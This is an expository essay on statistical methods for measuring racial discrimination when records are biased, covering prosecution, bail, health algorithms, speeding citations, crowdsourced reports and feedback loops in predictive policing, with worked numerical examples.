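A prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone faces people whom the police have already selected, perhaps unfairly. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that researchers can still measure discrimination by the prosecutor. Their estimand is

E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1],

where M = 1 means that police arrested the person, and Y(b, 1) and Y(w, 1) are the charging decisions if the prosecutor perceives that person as Black or as white. The imagined change comes after the arrest, as if someone had altered the race stated in the file.

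Researchers can identify this quantity if two conditions hold. The first, *subset ignorability*, requires that among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either perception. This would fail if, say, prosecutors read witness statements that researchers lacked, and such statements were more common in white people's cases. The second, overlap, requires both races to occur with every combination of recorded facts. Researchers can then take the racial difference in charging within each combination and average these differences over all the arrests.

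Gaebler and colleagues simulated police who discriminated both in making arrests and in writing reports. When the analysis included everything the prosecutor saw, it correctly estimated the prosecutor's discrimination, however biased the arrests were. When it left out the police report, it underestimated that discrimination. The researchers needed to know what the prosecutor knew about each arrest, but not why the police had made it.

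They also examined 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white ones. After adjusting for criminal history, alleged offences and other facts, they estimated that the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 higher. An unrecorded factor as influential as criminal history could not have changed the sign of this estimate, but one as influential as the alleged offences could have. In the most extreme case they considered, the estimated effect could have exceeded 13 points. They concluded that race had a limited effect on charging, which is reasonable if the files omitted nothing very important.

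In Bohren and colleagues' terms, this estimate measures direct discrimination by the prosecutor and leaves out systemic discrimination that comes through the arrest, the police report or the person's criminal record.

### Is subset ignorability a coincidence?

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) responded sharply to an earlier draft of this argument. They called subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition, meaning it holds only if several unknown quantities happen to balance exactly.

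In the example of stops, if officers perceived everyone in the data as white after the stop, they would use force against 30% of the white civilians but only 20% of the minority civilians, half of whom were low-threat. Subset ignorability therefore fails. If police never single out white civilians, and race is otherwise as good as random, subset ignorability can hold only if force is equally common in stops police would make of anyone and in stops they would make only of minorities. Knox and colleagues illustrate these two types of stop with assault and jaywalking, where equal rates of force are hard to believe. They also prove that if race is not as good as random to begin with, subset ignorability can hold only if selection bias and omitted-variable bias cancel exactly.

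However, the two biases can balance without a coincidence. If a prosecutor sees only a file and the researcher has the whole file, then among cases with identical files, nothing can lead the prosecutor to treat one type of arrest differently from another. Selection bias and omitted-variable bias are then both zero, so they balance trivially. Knox and colleagues accept that the condition follows if no unrecorded variable affects both decisions, but they object that observational data cannot guarantee this.

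That objection is more serious when the same person makes both decisions. When an officer stops someone and then uses force, the suspicion that led to the stop very probably affects the decision to use force, and few records measure that suspicion. A prosecutor who never met the suspect relies much more on documents that a researcher can obtain. In the 2022 version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues accept that measuring discrimination in an officer's use of force is "challenging", because it is hard to imagine changing perceived race partway through an encounter.

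Knox and colleagues also acknowledged that they had been imprecise in writing that causal quantities could not be identified "without these assumptions", since other assumptions could also identify them. They maintained that the alternatives were implausible for police use of force.

### The causal risk ratio

Both of these approaches concern people whom police have stopped or arrested. In *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2022) warn that the effect of race on police use of force among people who were stopped can have the opposite sign from discrimination in the population. It can be negative even if police, on average, stop minority civilians more readily and use more force against them. In their simple model, this can happen only if police would make some stops of white civilians that they would not make of minority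 civilians. Knox and colleagues assume that no such stops occur.

Zhao and colleagues instead compare the risk of force across all encounters, whether or not they lead to a stop:

causal risk ratio = recorded risk ratio × bias factor.

The bias factor is the ratio of minority to white civilians among stops, divided by the same ratio among encounters. In the example, there are two minority stops for every white one but equal numbers of encounters, so the bias factor is 2. Multiplying the recorded risk ratio of 25/30, or 0.83, by this factor gives a causal risk ratio of about 1.67, which matches the true risks of 25% and 15%.

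This method needs the racial mix of encounters but not their total number, which is much harder to estimate. It still assumes that the records are complete and that race is as good as randomly assigned, but it drops the second and third of Knox and colleagues' assumptions. In the New York data, the recorded risk of force was 1.29 times as high for Black civilians as for white ones. After the correction, the ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which outside data were used.

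Those outside data are poor substitutes for a count of encounters. One was a survey of residents of the New York metropolitan area, and the other was a national survey about contact with police. Restricting the national survey to large metropolitan areas reduced the estimate from 32.3 to 16.7. None of these estimates adjusted for where the encounter happened or what the civilian was doing. Zhao and colleagues also calculated ratios by precinct from census data, but a precinct's residents can differ greatly from the people police see there. For example, the precinct covering Central Park has 25 recorded residents.

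The two New York corrections assume very different levels of bias in stops. A risk ratio of 13.6 implies a bias factor of about 10.5, meaning that police were about that many times as likely to stop a Black civilian they encountered as a white one. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, about 90% of the stops of Black civilians would then be discriminatory, not 32%. A share of 32% would imply a bias factor of about 1.5 and a causal risk ratio of only 1.9. Much of the difference probably arises because the 32% estimate adjusts for differences in arrests between groups and precincts, while the 13.6 estimate does not.

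### Disagreements about estimands and about facts

Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Knox and colleagues want to count force that followed a discriminatory stop, while Gaebler and colleagues want to isolate one decision-maker at one moment. In the example, the two measures give 10 points and 5 points for the same officers, and more data would not show either to be wrong. Gaebler and colleagues add that every starting point leaves something out, since even an analysis of all encounters takes as given where the police chose to patrol.

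Other disagreements are factual. How many of the stops would police not have made if the civilian had been white? Does the file contain everything that influenced the second decision? What is the racial mix of the people officers see? Cameras, complete case files and better population data could help answer these questions. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for using mobility data, which record where people travel and could improve on counts of residents.

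Researchers can also choose a question that depends less on individual stops. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025) studies how the composition of a borough affects racial disproportionality in stop and search. This avoids the selection problem that Knox and colleagues describe, but it does not show how an officer would have treated the same person had their race been different.

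### When only some outcomes are visible

In other datasets, everyone is recorded but some people's outcomes are missing, like those of the jailed defendants in the earlier risk-score example. A lender does not learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and an employer does not see how rejected candidates would have worked. Computer scientists call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that decision-makers' past choices determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

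Suppose a judge handles 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants. "Misconduct" means missing a court date or being arrested again before trial.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 20% | 30% |
| Released, among those who would not | 80% | 80% |
| Released, among those who would | 40% | 40% |
| Overall release rate | 72% | 68% |
| Misconduct among those released | 11% | 18% |

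The court's data contain only the last two rows. The judge treats equally risky defendants alike, but the release rates differ by 4 points because the groups' risks differ. Misconduct among released defendants is a poor guide to those risks, because the judge detained many of the riskier people.

The data do limit what the true risk could be. Of the 1,000 Black defendants, 120 were released and committed misconduct, and the judge detained 320 whose conduct if released is unknown. Their true risk is therefore between 12% and 44%. For white defendants, it is between 8% and 36%. These ranges are too wide to show whether the judge discriminates.

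### Judges assigned almost at random

Courts often assign judges by who is on duty, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a lenient or strict judge more or less by chance. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use this to estimate the missing risks. If assignment is as good as random, all judges receive similar defendants, so outcomes under lenient judges provide evidence about the people whom stricter judges detain.

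If a colleague of this judge releases 90% of Black defendants, and 26% of those released commit misconduct, then between 23.4% and 33.4% of all Black defendants must be risky, a much narrower range than before. A judge who released everyone would reveal the exact figure, but no such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from those who come closest. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of Black defendants see misconduct rates of 18%, 22% and 26% among those released, a straight line through these rates gives 30% at full release. For white defendants, rates of 11%, 14% and 17% would give 20%.

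With these averages, the researcher can calculate how the first judge treats equally risky people. The judge released 40% of the Black defendants who would commit misconduct if released (12% of all Black defendants, out of 30%) and 80% of those who would not (56% out of 70%). The rates for white defendants are also 40% and 80%, so none of the 4-point gap in release rates comes from treating equally risky people differently.

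Arnold and colleagues applied this approach to arraignments in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. In the most conservative estimate, a gap of 4.2 points, or 62% of the total, remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Arnold and colleagues call this part *disparate impact*, after the legal doctrine under which courts judge a practice by its effects rather than its intent.

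The remaining 2.6 points reflect differences in average risk. Heavier policing or discrimination in housing and employment could have helped produce those differences, but the study holds these influences fixed. Its broader measure of misconduct also includes re-arrest, which depends on police as well as defendants.

Adding controls for criminal history and type of crime reduced the disparate impact by 0.7 points. Such controls would be appropriate in a study of the judge's direct response to race, but here they remove part of the disparity the researchers set out to measure, because a judge who relies heavily on criminal records may detain more Black defendants than equally risky white ones. Gaebler and colleagues' estimand would exclude that effect, so the two methods could give different answers even with perfect data on the same court.

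Random assignment cannot guarantee that the extrapolation is right. The defendants whom even lenient judges detain could be much riskier than a straight line suggests, perhaps more so in one group than in the other. Arnold and colleagues found similar results with different extrapolations. Unlike many studies of this kind, theirs did not have to assume that judges rank defendants in the same order. They needed a more detailed model of how judges decide to separate racial prejudice from accurate but unequal use of group averages, and they found evidence of both.

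### Extensions to algorithms

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extend the approach to software that recommends whom to release. Researchers can run the software on every defendant, so they know all its recommendations but not all the outcomes. The selection problem then reduces to four unknown numbers: the average risk of white defendants, the average risk of Black defendants, and the covariance between risk and the recommendation within each group. The covariances describe how closely the recommendations follow actual risk. The near-random assignment of defendants to judges can help to estimate all four numbers.

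Many datasets lack random assignment. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies which combinations of fairness and accuracy an algorithm could achieve when some outcomes are missing. If judges saw information that the data omit, the paper's method gives only ranges, and only for particular ways of scoring errors. Exact answers require assuming that released and detained people with the same recorded facts would have had the same outcomes on average, and that people with any given set of recorded facts had some chance of being released and some chance of being detained.

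Another option is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. For repeated decisions, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the real outcome for each accepted person and a model's prediction for each rejected one. It also distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden, such as a disease nobody has tested for, from outcomes that can only occur after acceptance, such as repayment of a loan.

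Such predictions can carry the original selection into the completed data. Suppose the first judge's file lists only race and the outcomes of released defendants. A model trained on it would predict misconduct for about 18% of the detained Black defendants, when the true figure is 56%. The overall risk for Black defendants in the completed file would then be 18% instead of 30%. More detailed records would correct this only if they included what the judge noticed about the people he or she detained.

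## How can biased measurement be told apart from a real difference?

Records can miss true cases, and they can also list cases that never happened. With p for the true rate and d for the detection rate, as before, let f be the false-positive rate, which is the share of people without the condition whom the data list as having it. The recorded rate is

r = dp + f(1 − p).

If we know both error rates, we can work backwards to the true rate:

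p = (r − f) / (d − f).

Suppose a screening programme flags 16% of group 1 and 24% of group 2 as having a disease. In group 1, it detects 60% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. In group 2, it detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Correcting for these errors gives a true rate of 20% in both groups (11/55 and 14/70), so measurement bias accounts for the whole 8-point gap.

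Epidemiologists call such unequal error *differential*. If both groups had the same error rates, the recorded gap would be (d − f) times the true gap. Equal error rates make a gap look smaller, but they cannot create or reverse one as long as d is larger than f. An analyst who wrongly applied group 1's error rates to both groups would estimate group 2's true rate at 34.5% and report a gap of 14.5 points where none exists.

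A reliable test of a random sample would reveal the error rates, as on the health register. The false-positive rate usually needs the most care. In group 2, an error of one point in f moves the corrected rate by about 1.1 points, four times as much as an error of one point in d, because healthy people outnumber ill ones four to one. The sample must also be representative. If the people in group 1 who accept the second test mostly have obvious symptoms, the programme might appear to detect 75% of cases instead of 60%. The corrected rate would then fall to 15.7%, creating a false gap of 4.3 points.

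The usual measures of a model's fairness cannot replace this information. In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues (2018) planted known biases in a dataset and checked whether six fairness measures could detect them. When the true rates differed between Black and White people, all six measures indicated substantial bias even in the version with no planted bias. Most of them barely changed when the researchers biased the labels.

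### Health costs and illness

A second measure of the same thing can expose errors in the first. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software predicts each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and it does not use race as an input.

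The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one academic hospital. Black patients' care cost 12% more on average than White patients' ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540), but Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions (1.9 compared with 1.2), so costs understated the gap in illness. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients'.

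The software gave Black patients the same scores as White patients who were less ill. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The software still looked fair when judged by costs, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the consequences in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions.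 The simulation had a larger effect partly because it used patients' actual health, while a model has to predict health from earlier insurance claims.

The count of chronic conditions could be biased because it leaves out undiagnosed conditions. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may miss more of their illness, and the true gap may be larger. But they also had more emergency visits and hospital stays, which gave doctors other chances to diagnose them. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These readings exist only for patients who were tested, but diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results would all have to err in the same direction to explain away the difference.

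If the second measure shares the bias of the first, a growing disparity can appear to shrink. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels of a set of face photographs. As the level of corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in a model's accuracy between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct ones. Disputed labels in chest X-ray data raise the same concern.

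### Speeding and speeding tickets

Sometimes researchers can observe behaviour without relying on the officials who record it. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) linked about 19.4 million location readings from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida to government records of speeding citations. The readings came from the ride-hailing company's app, which tracks drivers' locations.

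Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to receive a citation than White drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The phone data show who was speeding and the citations show whom the police recorded, so the detection rate for minority drivers was 1.24 to 1.33 times the rate for White drivers. If the two groups sped equally often, police data would still show a 24% to 33% difference between them.

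The phone data also don't rely on the speeds that officers write down. Goncalves and Mello found in 2021 that Florida Highway Patrol officers favored White drivers by recording speeds lower than they had driven.

Minority and white drivers had statistically indistinguishable rates of accidents and repeat offences, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). This counts against the explanation that officers stopped minority drivers more often because they expected them to be more dangerous. The analysis included only about 1,400 citations, so it could have missed a modest difference in repeat offending. *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023), a summary of an earlier version of the study, concluded that recorded recidivism reflects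 both reoffending and the amount of policing.

Lyft drivers have a strong incentive to drive carefully, so the difference could be larger or smaller among other drivers. This limits whom the estimate describes but does not make the comparison between Lyft drivers unfair. The data on race are also imperfect. The researchers trained a model on the photographs and self-reported race of the 45.7% of drivers who were registered voters, then used it to infer the race of the rest. Random errors in these inferences would mix the groups and make the difference look smaller than it is.

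Cameras offer another independent record. *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* uses phone location data from about 46 million trips in the Chicago region to estimate the racial mix of drivers on each road. Citations from speed cameras matched that mix better than police stops did. Speed cameras record every passing car in the same way, but a city that installed most of them in Black neighbourhoods would still give Black drivers a disproportionate share of the fines. The estimated racial mix could also be wrong, because it assumes that drivers have the same racial mix as the neighbourhoods they live in.

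### Duplicate reports

Cities rely on residents to report fallen trees, potholes and similar problems. A neighbourhood that sends in few reports may have few problems, or its residents may seldom report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) show that duplicate reports of the same problem can be used to distinguish these explanations, which they prove is impossible without duplicates.

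The first report establishes that a problem exists. After that, the speed at which other residents report it reveals the reporting rate, λ:

λ = number of duplicate reports / total time in which duplicates could arrive.

If reports arrive independently and at a constant rate, the average wait for the first report is 1/λ.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 100 reported problems, and the city inspects each one ten days after the first report. In those ten days, residents file 50 duplicate reports in North and 20 in South. The reporting rates are therefore 0.05 and 0.02 per problem per day, so the average wait for a first report is 20 days in North and 50 in South. If an unreported problem lasts 30 days before someone clears it, residents report about 78% of problems in North and 45% in South. The true totals are then about 129 and 222, although the recorded counts are equal.

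The period for counting duplicates must be defined carefully. If researchers stopped just before the second report, they would always count zero. Liu and colleagues start at the first report and stop when the city inspects the problem or starts work on it, or after a fixed maximum period.

They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. For a typical hazardous tree, the estimated average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Residents reported problems faster in neighbourhoods that were richer and better educated and had a larger share of White residents. Places with more recorded incidents per tree had slightly lower reporting rates, so taking low counts as a sign of under-reporting would often have meant choosing the wrong neighbourhoods.

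The researchers checked their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York in August 2020, because they knew roughly when the damage occurred. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay and found a correlation of 0.88 between the groups' predicted and actual delays. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing kinds of incident than at predicting how long a single incident will go unreported.

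Duplicate reports can also make the estimated rate too high. This happens if neighbours encourage one another to call, because their reports are then not independent. It also happens if problems that are hard to see are never reported, because the reported ones are then unusually visible. New York identified duplicates only among the 63% of requests it inspected, but Chicago's data do not have that limitation, and the results there were broadly similar. The method works poorly for private problems such as bed bugs, and it would not help with an ordinary arrest register, which rarely contains several independent reports of one offence.

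### Several imperfect indicators

When every available measure may be wrong, researchers can treat the true quantity as a *latent variable*, which nobody observes directly but which affects several recorded indicators. To compare two groups, they must assume that at least one indicator works the same way in both.

Suppose a laboratory reading averages 10 in group 1 and 14 in group 2, while doctors rate the severity of illness at 5 on average in both groups. If the reading is always twice the true severity, the true averages are 5 and 7, and doctors rate group 2 two points too low. If the doctors' ratings are correct, both groups are equally ill and the reading is four points too high in group 2. The data fit both explanations, and adding more measures of severity would help only if researchers knew which to trust, because measures that share a bias can agree with each other.

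Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, apply this idea to natural disasters. The losses a county reports depend on its capacity to collect data as well as on the damage. The researchers look for proxies, such as sensor readings, that reflect the damage but not how officials report it. They first use a neural network to estimate severity from the proxies alone. They then use a second network to look for reporting bias in the part of the reported losses that severity does not explain. Finally, they compare places whose reports appear biased with places that had a similar disaster but whose reports appear unbiased.

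The simulations include proxies that are free of reporting bias by design, so good results there do not show that real sensors are free of it. Sensors can also miss some causes of damage. If they measured wind but not building quality, a county with flimsy houses would suffer more real damage at the same wind speed, and the method could mistake the excess for over-reporting. The method also needs some unbiased reports for comparison, and there would be none if every county under-reported its losses.

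### Late diagnosis, faster decline and fewer visits

Several disparities can affect the same medical record. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, estimate three of them together. They assume that

severity = severity at first visit + rate of progression × time since first visit.

Groups may differ in how ill patients are at their first visit, how fast the disease progresses, and how often equally ill patients see a doctor. Faster progression is a real difference in health, while less frequent visits affect how much of an illness doctors record. A late first visit means the disease developed for longer before anyone recorded it.

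Ignoring one of these disparities distorts the estimates of severity. A model that ignores differences in visit frequency treats a lack of visits as a sign of good health. In simulations, such a model underestimated the severity of illness in the underserved group by 0.37 standard deviations of the reference group's severity at the first visit. A model that ignored differences in initial severity underestimated it by 0.89 standard deviations, while the full model was off by 0.02.

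The researchers then studied 2,942 heart failure patients in a New York hospital system. As indicators of the disease, they used the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, blood pressure and heart rate. They estimated that when patients first came for care, the disease was about 3.0 years further along in Black patients than in White patients, and about 3.8 years further along in Asian patients than in White patients. Black patients also saw doctors 10% less often than equally ill White patients.

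These estimates assume that a given severity produces the same readings, on average, in every group. Chiang and colleagues note that the model would not be identified if group membership could affect the readings directly. If all four readings looked worse in one group at the same severity, the model would overestimate that group's severity. One indicator known to work the same way in every group would, in principle, be enough to put the groups on a common scale.

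The records also leave out people who died before receiving any care, so if such deaths were more common among Black people, the true delay in reaching care could be longer than the estimate. Patients who also see doctors outside the hospital system would appear to make fewer visits than they do. To limit this second problem, the researchers included only patients who probably received most of their heart care within the system.

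### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Researchers rarely have a trustworthy second measure of offending, so they often have to assume which group's offences the police miss more often. Suppose the police re-arrest 30% of White defendants and 40% of Black defendants, and never arrest an innocent person. The true rates depend on the assumed detection rates:

| Detection rates, White and Black | Reoffending, White and Black | True gap (points) |
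|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| 70% and 70% | 42.9% and 57.1% | 14.3 |
| 80% and 60% | 37.5% and 66.7% | 29.2 |

Swapping the two detection rates changes the result from no gap at all to one nearly three times the size of the recorded gap.

The same kind of assumption affects whether a risk score appears fair. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) assumes that the arrest records of Black defendants are complete but that some White defendants reoffended without being caught. It then calculates how much various measures of fairness could change.

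The commercial risk score COMPAS was calibrated for re-arrest, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of re-arrest for Black and White defendants. If as few as 7% of White defendants had reoffended undetected, the score would probably have failed a calibration test for actual reoffending, regardless of which defendants they were. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, Black defendants had received high scores more often than White defendants, which some people attributed to the groups' different re-arrest rates. If 12% of White defendants had reoffended undetected, the groups' true reoffending rates would be equal, but under most assumptions about who those defendants were, the differences in error rates would be even larger than the recorded ones.

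The researchers also built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and the score overestimated White offenders' risk of re-arrest. If about 3% of White offenders had reoffended undetected, the score could be well calibrated for reoffending. If more than about 13% had, it could underestimate their risk of reoffending. The same score could therefore be too harsh on White offenders, accurate or too lenient, depending on how many reoffended undetected.

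Fawkes and colleagues reproduced these bounds with a more general computational method, but warned that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. The crucial assumption here is that the police miss more White reoffenders than Black ones. This is plausible for drug offences, since Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys suggesting that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

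For some violent crimes, the error may be in the opposite direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states, each with one victim and one offender. Within states, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery. Lower arrest rates in places with a larger share of Black offenders largely explained this pattern. The researchers suggest that the police may put fewer resources into solving less serious violent crimes against Black victims, or that Black communities may cooperate less with the police because of past mistreatment.

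Even the direction of the difference is uncertain. Black offenders appeared more likely to be arrested in some of their regressions and less likely in others, depending on which crimes the analysis included. They also cite Lantz and Wenger, who found lower arrest rates overall for incidents with Black offenders. But when Black and White people committed a crime together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Comparing people involved in the same crime removes many differences between incidents, though crimes that people of different races commit together may be unusual.

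The incident data include only crimes known to the police, so they probably overstate the share of all offences that lead to arrest. If victims in Black communities report fewer crimes, the police miss even more of the offences committed there than the data show. A correction that assumes more undetected offending by White people might therefore improve the figures for drug arrests but make those for robbery less accurate.

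## How can the effect of feedback be separated from the difference it started with?

In the Eastside example, the police used each year's arrest records to allocate the next year's patrols. Drawn out over time, that loop becomes a chain:

records₁ → patrols₂ → records₂ → patrols₃ → records₃.

Actual crime affects every set of records, and the first set may already reflect years of uneven policing. The effect of feedback is the difference between today's gap and the gap that would exist if patrols had stayed as they were at the start. Nobody observes that second gap, so researchers have to model it or find a comparison that approximates it.

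### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime and one record each. Every day a patrol picks one district, with probability equal to its share of the records, and adds one record there. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it works like drawing a coloured ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour.

The first patrol is equally likely to go to either district. If it goes to district 1, that district has two of the three records and a two-thirds chance of getting the next patrol. The chance that district 1 gets both of the first two patrols is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. District 2 has the same chance of getting both, which leaves a 1/3 chance that each district gets one. Likewise, after any number of patrols, every possible split between the districts is equally likely. In the long run, district 1's share of the records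 settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. It falls outside 40% to 60% in 80% of runs, even though the districts have equal crime.

Early patrols matter most. The first moves a district's share from 50% to 67% or 33%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Chance also matters less when each district starts with more records. With ten each, the share ends outside the 40–60% range in only 37% of runs.

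*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses urn models to study software that recommends patrol locations from past crime records. In its data, the two Oakland districts with the most incidents had 609 and 379, so the first had 62% of their combined total. If two districts with equal crime started from those numbers, then in more than 95% of runs the first would end with 58% to 65% of the records, and feedback would preserve the starting gap almost unchanged. Averaged over many runs of this equal-crime model, each district's share stays the same, because rises in some runs offset falls in others.

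### When the true rates differ

In the next version of the model, a patrol adds a record only if it finds a crime. Suppose 10% of visits to district 1 find one, compared with 11% in district 2. Ensign and colleagues proved that district 2's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%, whereas patrolling in proportion to crime would give it about 52%. Each visit there is slightly more likely to add a record, each record leads to more patrols, and nothing in the model offsets this effect.

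This can take a very long time. If each district starts with one record, district 2 would typically need billions of records to reach a 90% share, because the urn keeps every old record. If the police instead used only last year's records, as in the Eastside example, the ratio between the districts would grow by 10% a year and district 2 would reach 90% after about 23 years. The speed therefore depends on how long the system keeps old records as well as on the difference in crime.

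Residents' reports limit the feedback loop because they come from both districts wherever the patrols go. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as patrol discoveries, the same model gives district 2 a final share of 53.6%, slightly above the correct 52.4% but far from 100%.

### Oakland and Bogotá

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested a published algorithm from PredPol, a leading seller of predictive policing software, on drug crime records from Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated drug use across the city from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. The estimated rate of use was fairly even, but areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, with largely non-White and low-income populations, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

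Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. This disparity comes entirely from the starting data, because the simulated patrols added no records that could feed back into the algorithm. In a second run, Lum and Isaac raised recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted places and elsewhere then grew wider than in the first run. The difference between the two runs is the effect of feedback, but its size depends on the assumed 20%.

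PredPol has said that it does not use drug offences or arrests to make predictions. Lum, who worked with Isaac at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), replied in the group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. Isaac (2018) adds in *Human in the Loop* that they chose drug crime because the health survey offered an independent comparison. He also cites an email in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict. Even so, the Oakland result may not carry over to crimes such as burglary, which the police usually learn about from victims.

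In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated a predictive policing system that uses only victims' reports. They took crime and reporting rates from a survey of Bogotá's 19 districts. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims in the previous half-year but only 13% of victims had told the police, so about 2.3% of residents filed a report. In Kennedy, 13% of residents had been victims and 28% of victims had told the police, so about 3.6% of residents filed a report.

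Each day the software chose 50 squares of one square kilometre each as crime hot spots. On average, it chose 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén but 126.1% of the true number in Kennedy. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district where few victims reported crimes, a square needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to be chosen.

The simulated patrols discovered no crimes, so feedback did not contribute to these errors. Using victims' reports removes the feedback loop created by patrols but leaves measurement bias. In the urn model, reports like Bogotá's would limit the runaway feedback but shift patrols towards the wrong districts.

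Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This correction brought the number of predicted hot spots closer to the true number, but it often picked the wrong squares because it adjusted every square in a district by the same factor. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) proposes another way to estimate crime patterns from incomplete reports and demonstrates it on a similar simulation of Bogotá.

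### Why a snapshot is not enough

Suppose a register has 700 records from district 1 and 300 from district 2. In the equal-crime urn, this split is exactly as likely as 500 and 500. It would also be unsurprising if the police patrolled both districts equally and district 1 had 70% of the crime. As with the health register, figures from a single moment fit both histories.

In this model, even knowing the date of every record would not help separate the effect of feedback from the starting difference. The probability of a particular sequence of records depends only on how many records each district ends up with, not on their order. District 1's share therefore settles down just as it would if every record had a fixed 70% chance of coming from there. A system with a shorter memory can produce a visible trend, but a real change in crime can produce one too.

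We can use a log of patrols to distinguish the two histories. If the police made about 700 visits to district 1 and 300 to district 2, then each visit produced about one record in both districts, and the gap in records comes from where the police patrolled.

### Patrol logs, random patrols and staggered introduction

Suppose a police force starts with twice as many patrols in district 1 as in district 2, then adopts software that allocates patrols by past records. Some years later, 850 of every 1,000 patrols go to district 1. They find a crime on 12% of visits there and 10% of visits to district 2, which gives 102 records and 15, a ratio of 6.8 to 1. The patrol log divides this ratio into three factors:

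6.8 = 1.2 (crimes found per visit) × 2 (patrols at the start) × 2.83 (growth in the patrol ratio).

These factors describe how the ratio arose, but they are not independent. The real difference in crime may have caused some of the growth in patrols, so removing that difference at the start could have reduced the third factor too.

The first factor could also be misleading. If the software sends officers to district 1 on the nights when it expects the most crime, the 12% will exaggerate the usual level there. To check, the force could choose the destination of one patrol in ten by tossing a coin, so that past records don't influence where those patrols go. But the force would need about 3,800 random patrols in each district for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 10%. Random patrols would also not correct for officers who notice more of the crime in one district than in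 the other.

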